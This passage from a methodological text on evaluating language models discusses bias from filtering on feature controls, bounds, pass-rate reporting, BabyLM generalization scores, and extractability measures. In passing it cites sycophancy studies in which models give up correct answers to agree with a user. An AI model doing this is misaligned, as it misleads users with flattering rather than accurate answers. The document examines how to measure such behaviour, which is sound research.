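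A bias score lies between −1 and 1, so in the two-task example the small model's unfiltered mean is between (−0.8 − 1)/2 = −0.9 and (−0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.1. The large model's mean is −0.5, so these bounds don't show which model is higher. It is more useful to find the small model's score on H that would make the two means equal, which is −0.2. The large model is ahead only if the small one would have scored below that. This is quite likely if the small model can barely recognise the linguistic feature, because it then has only the surface feature to rely on, but the researchers have to argue that this is the case.

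These bounds apply to behaviour. If the question is about preference and the model doesn't represent the feature, there is no missing value to bound, so researchers have to return to the shared tasks.

When each participant or question appears in only one condition, nobody can identify the shared group directly, and bounds are the main option. Suppose researchers give two models separate random samples of 100 questions. The small model passes the knowledge check on 60 and the large one on 80. If the large model knows everything the small one knows, about 60 of its 80 questions are of the kind that both would pass. Suppose it gets 40 of the 80 right on the main test:

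- The number right among the 60 is lowest if all 20 other questions are among the correct ones, which leaves 20 of 60, or 33%.
- It is highest if all 20 others are among the wrong ones, which leaves 40 of 60, or 67%.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives bounds of this kind for patients who would survive under either treatment. It then widens the range at both ends to allow for sampling error.

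*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested whether dropout had biased its results. Of 766 people, 32 dropped out during a conversation meant to debunk a conspiracy theory, 3 during a conversation about something else, and none while reading a list of information. The main analysis counted those who left as having kept their original beliefs. As a stricter test, the researchers compared two conditions at a time and removed the most extreme results from the one with fewer dropouts until both had lost equal shares. Every statistically significant effect kept its direction, although the range of estimates for at least one reached zero once the researchers allowed for sampling error.

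The bounds were tight enough to be useful because few people had left. Aronow and colleagues give a formula for any number of conditions that does not assume that people who pass in one condition would also pass in another. Researchers trim a share of the results from the top or bottom of each condition to find the lowest and highest possible averages for people who would pass in every condition. This share is the sum of the failure rates in the other conditions divided by the pass rate in this one. With two conditions and a failure rate of 5% in each, it is 5/95, or about 5%. With five conditions and a failure rate of 20% in each, it is 80/80, so researchers would have no results left to draw a conclusion from. In the nuclear weapons survey, the bounds for the conditions overlapped and were largely uninformative.

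### Reporting pass rates by group

Readers can judge the risk of bias only if they know how much the filter removed from each group. For the RoBERTa study, this means reporting how many runs passed for each amount of pretraining and each feature, at each of the three learning rates. A total for the whole study would not be enough, because a 20% loss could be spread evenly or fall entirely on the smallest models.

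Hossain and colleagues' filter kept 28.2% of the 8,746 records (roughly 2,500) for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 66.1% (roughly 5,800) for Llama-3.1-8B. They also report how often the models preferred older answers before and after filtering.

Before filtering, all four models preferred the older answer on nearly the same share of all records, between 53% and 54.4%. That measure includes records for which the model never learned the newer answer, so it could hide a real difference in preference. But the difference that appears after filtering could also come from which records remain for each model. Records about heads of state, for example, produced conflicts at two to three times the rate of the next category. If they made up a larger share of Llama's filtered records, its rate would be higher even if it treated any given fact the same way as the other models. Comparing rates on only the records that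 passed the filter for all four models would distinguish these explanations.

Pass rates can also show that a comparison is impossible. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which studies models that give up a correct answer to agree with a user, reports how many examples passed all its screens for each model and condition. When the user objected without giving a reason, Gemma-2-9B-it changed its answer on only 0.8% of the eligible questions. That left 12 examples, too few for the researchers to analyse that condition for Gemma. If the paper had reported only an average over the remaining conditions, readers would not have known why this one was missing.

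### Keeping only questions the model answers correctly

Many recent studies keep only the questions that a model can already answer, a filter that resembles a feature control. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether models tell the user when a document contradicts what they know. A model can do this only if it knows the right answer, so the researchers kept the questions that each of five frontier models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Of 142 suitable questions, 86 passed.

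All five models were scored on the same 86 questions, so the filter can't favor one model by giving it an easier set. But it limits the result to knowledge that all five share. A model may be less likely to challenge a document about facts it knows less securely, and the filter is most likely to have removed questions about those facts.

Filtering on correct answers can also change what a score measures. Tests of sycophancy often ask a question, push back on the answer and count how often the model changes it. This count combines harmful changes, from right to wrong, with changes from wrong to right, which may be improvements. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that a set with more initially wrong answers allows more improvements, so the combined rate can change even when the models don't differ. It recommends reporting the two rates separately. If researchers keep only the correct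 answers, they count only harmful changes, and the result can't be compared with a rate that covers all questions.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how much researchers can miss by focusing on correct answers. They studied circuits, which are small subsets of a model's components proposed to explain a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations of all the other components, for example with averages, and check whether the model still gives the same answers.

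In one task, the model completed sentences such as "After Ana and Ben met, Ben gave the keys to". Four circuits for GPT-2 small chose the same name as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but matched it on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. Testing only on prompts the model got right would have made all four circuits look nearly perfect.

An average over all prompts would have hidden the problem almost as well, because errors were rare. In one test set, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts. At that rate, a circuit that matches 99.5% of the correct answers and 15.2% of the errors still agrees with the model on about 99% of all prompts. Adding components that one circuit had left out raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points, so the errors were not random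 noise.

Part of the contrast between right and wrong answers arises because models tend to make errors when two answers are almost equally likely, and a small disturbance can then change the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by a similarly narrow margin. For a small circuit in Llama 3.1 8B on difficult science questions, agreement was 80.0% on all correct answers and 54.9% on errors. On the correct answers with matching margins, it was 46.7%, lower than on the errors, so keeping only correct answers had mostly selected easy decisions in this case. For GPT-2 small on the sentences about names, the circuits still did worse on errors after the same matching, so they did not capture something specific to the model's mistakes.

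## Reporting results without dropping failed controls

Researchers can keep a model's results when it fails a feature control. They can show the failed cases next to the others, average the control scores into the final score, or replace the pass-or-fail rule with a measure of how easily the model learns each feature.

### Showing failed cases in gray

Warstadt and colleagues take the first option in their plots for individual tasks, which show failed results as gray points. Readers can see how many results failed, which models they came from and what their bias scores were. If a small model's gray points all lie near −1, its classifiers relied on the surface feature, but this isn't evidence of a preference.

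Gray points still don't show how badly a control failed, because scores of 0.69 and 0.05 look the same. Plotting each bias score against its linguistic control score would show the difference. If a classifier guesses whenever it can't read the linguistic feature, its control score is also its highest possible bias score, so researchers could draw that limit as a diagonal line. A filter at 0.7 would remove a model that scores 0.6 on both, even though that model would lie on the line, having followed the linguistic rule wherever it could.

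Neither plot settles what to do about averages, since researchers still have to decide whether the failed cases count.

### Averaging the controls into the score

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports results from the 2023 challenge on 11 subtasks of the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, including five feature controls and six ambiguous tasks. The ambiguous tasks pair three linguistic features (adjectives, main verbs and the control construction) with two surface features (whether "the" is present, and whether "the" comes before "a"). The main results give each model's mean across all 11 subtasks, and an appendix gives the average for the ambiguous tasks alone.

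These two figures can differ in sign. RoBERTa-base scores 0.24 overall but −0.37 on the ambiguous tasks, and Llama 2, a 2023 model with 70 billion weights, scores 0.26 and −0.24. Neither table includes the control scores, but if the overall score T is the mean of all 11 subtasks and A is the ambiguous average, the control average is

C = (11T − 6A) / 5.

For RoBERTa-base, this gives (11 × 0.24 + 6 × 0.37) / 5 ≈ 0.97.

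| Model | Words of pretraining | Overall score | Ambiguous tasks | Implied control average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualizer | 100 million | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.65 |
| BootBERT | 100 million | 0.28 | −0.22 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 | Over a trillion | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion | 0.24 | −0.37 | 0.97 |
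| MLSM | 10 million | 0.17 | −0.37 | 0.82 |

The last column is inferred by assuming that the mean includes the controls, which the paper doesn't say outright. The main table supports this assumption. One of its 13 rows repeats another row's scores, apparently by mistake, but the other 12 all imply control averages between 0.65 and 0.99. A wrong assumption could easily have produced impossible values above 1.

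Averaging changes what the scale means. A model with perfect controls that follows the surface feature on every ambiguous task scores

(5 × 1 + 6 × (−1)) / 11 ≈ −0.09.

A model that has learned nothing and always gives the same answer scores 0 on every subtask, so it ranks above the first model. A model with perfect controls but no preference scores 5/11, or about 0.45. An overall score above 0 therefore doesn't establish a linguistic preference, and reading it that way would misclassify RoBERTa-base.

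The overall score can also hide differences between models or create them. BootBERT and the smaller ELC-BERT differ by only 0.01 overall, but BootBERT has a clear surface preference and ELC-BERT has almost none. ELC-BERT's weaker control results offset this advantage in the overall score. RoBERTa-base and MLSM have the same average on the ambiguous tasks, so their overall scores differ only because of their control results.

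Averaging has an advantage over deletion because a failed control lowers a model's score instead of removing the model's hardest tasks from the score. That suits a competition meant to reward both representing linguistic features and preferring them, but readers need separate averages to tell which of the two a model lacks.

Even the ambiguous average can mislead, because strong preferences in opposite directions can average out to a mild one. Llama 2 scores 0.93 when the control construction competes with the presence of "the" and −0.96 when the main verb competes with word order, but its average is −0.24, which looks like a mild surface preference.

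### Differences between runs

The scores also vary between fine-tuning runs. Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, which introduced BootBERT, fine-tuned each model 15 times per task, using three learning rates and five random seeds. The paper leaves the controls out of the averages and plots them next to the ambiguous tasks in an appendix. It reports the scores as percentages, which are divided by 100 here:

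| Model | Words of pretraining | Mean bias score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTG-BERT | 10 million | −0.43 | 0.35 |
| BootBERT | 10 million | −0.77 | 0.10 |
| LTG-BERT | 100 million | −0.43 | 0.11 |
| BootBERT | 100 million | −0.68 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa | 100 million | −0.66 | 0.27 |

BootBERT and ELC-BERT are both based on LTG-BERT. When trained on 10 million words, LTG-BERT scores 0.34 higher than BootBERT on average, but scores vary so much between runs that a single run of each would put BootBERT ahead about 17% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. Samuel attributes most of BootBERT's disadvantage to one feature, the form of the main verb, which LTG-BERT reliably prefers.

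Repeated runs also cast doubt on the score of the competition's winner, ELC-BERT. Its official entry averaged 0.10 on the ambiguous tasks, which suggests a weak linguistic preference. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023), which introduced the model, reports a mean of −0.26 over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the official result may have been a lucky run. Samuel points out that the competition used the same sentences for validation and testing, so entrants may also have benefited from choosing their settings on the test data. ELC-BERT still did better than LTG-BERT, which averaged −0.42, so its design may weaken the surface preference without reversing it.

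### Measuring how easily a model learns a feature

The third option is to treat the control as a matter of degree. A feature's *extractability* is how easily a classifier can learn it from a model's representations. Researchers usually measure it by Voita and Titov's description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each 0 or 1, so that a plain code takes 1 bit per label. For an easy feature, the classifier needs only 100 labels before it gives each correct label a probability of about 97%, which costs 0.05 bits. For a hard feature, it guesses until it has had 500 labels and then does equally well. The description lengths are

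100 + 900 × 0.05 = 145 bits and 500 + 500 × 0.05 = 525 bits.

After training on all 1,000 labels, the classifier detects both features equally well, so both would pass a feature control with the same score, even though their description lengths differ by a factor of 3.6.

Lovering and colleagues used this measure to predict which feature a model would use. They distinguish a *target* feature, which always gives the right label, from a *spurious* feature, which usually accompanies it in the training data. The relative extractability of the target is

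description length of the spurious feature / description length of the target feature.

A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to learn. If the hard feature were the target in the example, the ratio would be 145/525, or about 0.28.

Training their classifiers updates all of the model's weights, so the measure reflects how easily the model learns a feature during fine-tuning. A probe on frozen activations could give a different result.

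### How much evidence a model needs

Lovering and colleagues started with training data in which the two features always occurred together or not at all. They then replaced 0.1% to 50% of the examples with ones that had only the spurious feature and were labeled 0. These examples are evidence against the spurious feature, much like the inoculating sentences in the RoBERTa study.

Their first experiment used a small network trained from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2:

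| Target feature | Description length of target (kilobits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 176 | 0.002 |
| Contains two equal numbers in a row | 242 | 0.001 |
| First number equals the last | 398 | 0.001 |

When the target was the presence of the number 1, the network stopped making errors on spurious-only examples once they made up 0.1% of the data (200 examples). When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, it kept making errors on these examples even when they made up a large share of the data.

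The second experiment fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. One target feature was subject-verb agreement, and one spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious one.

Lovering and colleagues built 20 such pairs of features from three grammatical phenomena. For each pair, they looked for the lowest share of spurious-only examples at which the model's F1 score exceeded 0.99, and correlated this share with description length. A negative correlation with the ratio means that models needed less evidence when the target was relatively easy to extract:

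| Model | Correlation with the ratio | With the target's length alone | With the spurious feature's length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

BERT and T5 could learn all 20 target features with over 99% accuracy when tested on the target alone, so both would have passed every feature control at any reasonable threshold. But the amount of evidence they needed to use the target instead of the spurious feature varied widely. Relative extractability, or how easy the target was to extract compared with the spurious feature, accounted for much of that variation. For some pairs in which the target was easier to extract, T5 used it even when the training data gave no reason to prefer it.

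The description length of the target linguistic feature alone poorly predicted the model's preference, especially for RoBERTa and GPT-2. A control on that feature therefore provides little evidence about preference without a control on the competing feature, even when both are measured on a graded scale.

With only 20 pairs, these correlations are imprecise. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.93 to −0.59 for BERT and from −0.77 to −0.07 for GPT-2, so the differences between models may be due to chance. The pairs share features, so they are not fully independent.

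A more serious problem is that the predictor and the outcome overlap. Sentences with only the target feature were hard to generate, so Lovering and colleagues measured the target's description length by training a classifier to separate sentences with both features from those with only the spurious one. The main experiment trains the model on the same two kinds of sentences, plus sentences with neither feature. We should expect a model that learns this distinction quickly in one experiment to do so in the other. The spurious feature's description length doesn't have this problem, and it predicted the outcome fairly well by itself for every model except T5.

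### Changing the training method or the feature

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea with rewards instead of labels. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a second model scored how positive each continuation was. GPT-2 received a higher reward for a positive continuation if the prompt had the target feature, and for a negative one if it didn't. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of 10. The target feature was a rating above 6, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

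When the training prompts had either both the target and spurious features or neither, GPT-2 scored higher on prompts with only one of them if the target was relatively easy to extract. When the target was harder to extract, GPT-2 also needed more training prompts with only the spurious feature before it did well on new prompts of that kind. The rating task required 5% spurious-only prompts, and a task based on counting whitespace required 50%.

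Training never included prompts with only the target feature. On these prompts, more evidence helped on the rating task but not on most of the others. A model can learn that the spurious feature alone doesn't count without learning that the target feature alone does. Lovering and colleagues didn't test their language models on target-only sentences, so their results may overstate how often those models adopted the target feature.

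Cruz and colleagues also left out runs that earned little reward on prompts with neither feature, because training had evidently failed. This again excludes runs based on how training turned out, and it may have removed more runs with hard targets than with easy ones.

None of these experiments changed a feature's extractability while keeping the feature the same, so something else about the harder features could explain the results. Lovering and colleagues suggest training a model on an intermediate task, such as analysing sentence structure, to make a feature easier to extract before the main fine-tuning.

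Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made such a change directly, though in much simpler networks. They generated data with two features and controlled each feature's predictivity (how often it gives the right label) and availability (how easily a network can extract it). They increased availability by making the feature's numbers larger. They then compared each network's reliance on the features with that of an optimal classifier, since relying partly on a weaker feature can be reasonable when both carry information.

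Networks with nonlinear layers relied too much on the more available feature, and could prefer it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear ones. Hermann and colleagues found the same bias in an image classifier when they represented the features as the colors of a circle and a square and made the less predictive shape larger. They changed availability while holding predictivity fixed, so the results are evidence that availability affects use. They don't establish that the effect is equally strong in a pretrained language model, where nobody can set a feature's availability so directly.

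Recent experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, suggest that one number per feature can usually predict which of two features wins when they always occur together in training and are separated in the test. The experiments covered 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, such as whether a text is in Spanish, contains code or makes false claims. Researchers gave each feature a strength, much like a chess rating, and used the difference between two strengths to predict which feature wins and by how much. For pairs left out when fitting the strengths, this predicted the winner 92% of the time with fine-tuning and 97% with linear probes.

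However, the strengths for fine-tuning and for probes had a rank correlation of only 0.63, so a ranking from one method doesn't reliably predict the ranking from the other. For some pairs of features, which feature the model learned also depended on how their values were combined. A model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Assigning each feature a fixed strength can't explain this result. When two features were roughly equal in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuned models gave nearly every text the same label. Such a model scores about 0 on the bias scale and so looks neutral, although it uses neither feature.

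### What a graded measure keeps and what it assumes

A graded measure preserves differences among models that pass a threshold and among those that fail it. It also keeps every model in the comparison on every task, which avoids the selection bias that filtering can introduce.

Extractability also suggests a less arbitrary standard than 0.7. Lovering and colleagues propose that a model represents a feature sufficiently if the feature is as available to it as surface features of the text, which means a relative extractability of about 1. The result depends on the surface feature used for comparison, so the same linguistic feature could meet the standard against sentence length and fall short against title case. This is appropriate for a question about preference, but it can't show whether the model represents the feature at all.

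A long description length doesn't prove that a feature is missing either. In the experiment with number sequences, two of the target features took more than the 200 kilobits a plain code would have needed, because the early classifiers overfitted their small training sets and predicted the next labels worse than guessing would have. A short description length should be compared with the length for an untrained copy of the model, just as a probe's accuracy should.

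The measure also depends on the classifier, the learning rate and the order of the examples, so it needs repeated runs as much as a control score does. Flaws in the control's sentences, such as the link between tense and label in the irregular-verb control, also affect the measure.

Giving the control a graded score doesn't show that a model prefers one feature over another if it can't learn the other. Researchers can report how much evidence it took to make each model use the linguistic feature. For a model that can't learn that feature, they can report that no amount they tried was enough.
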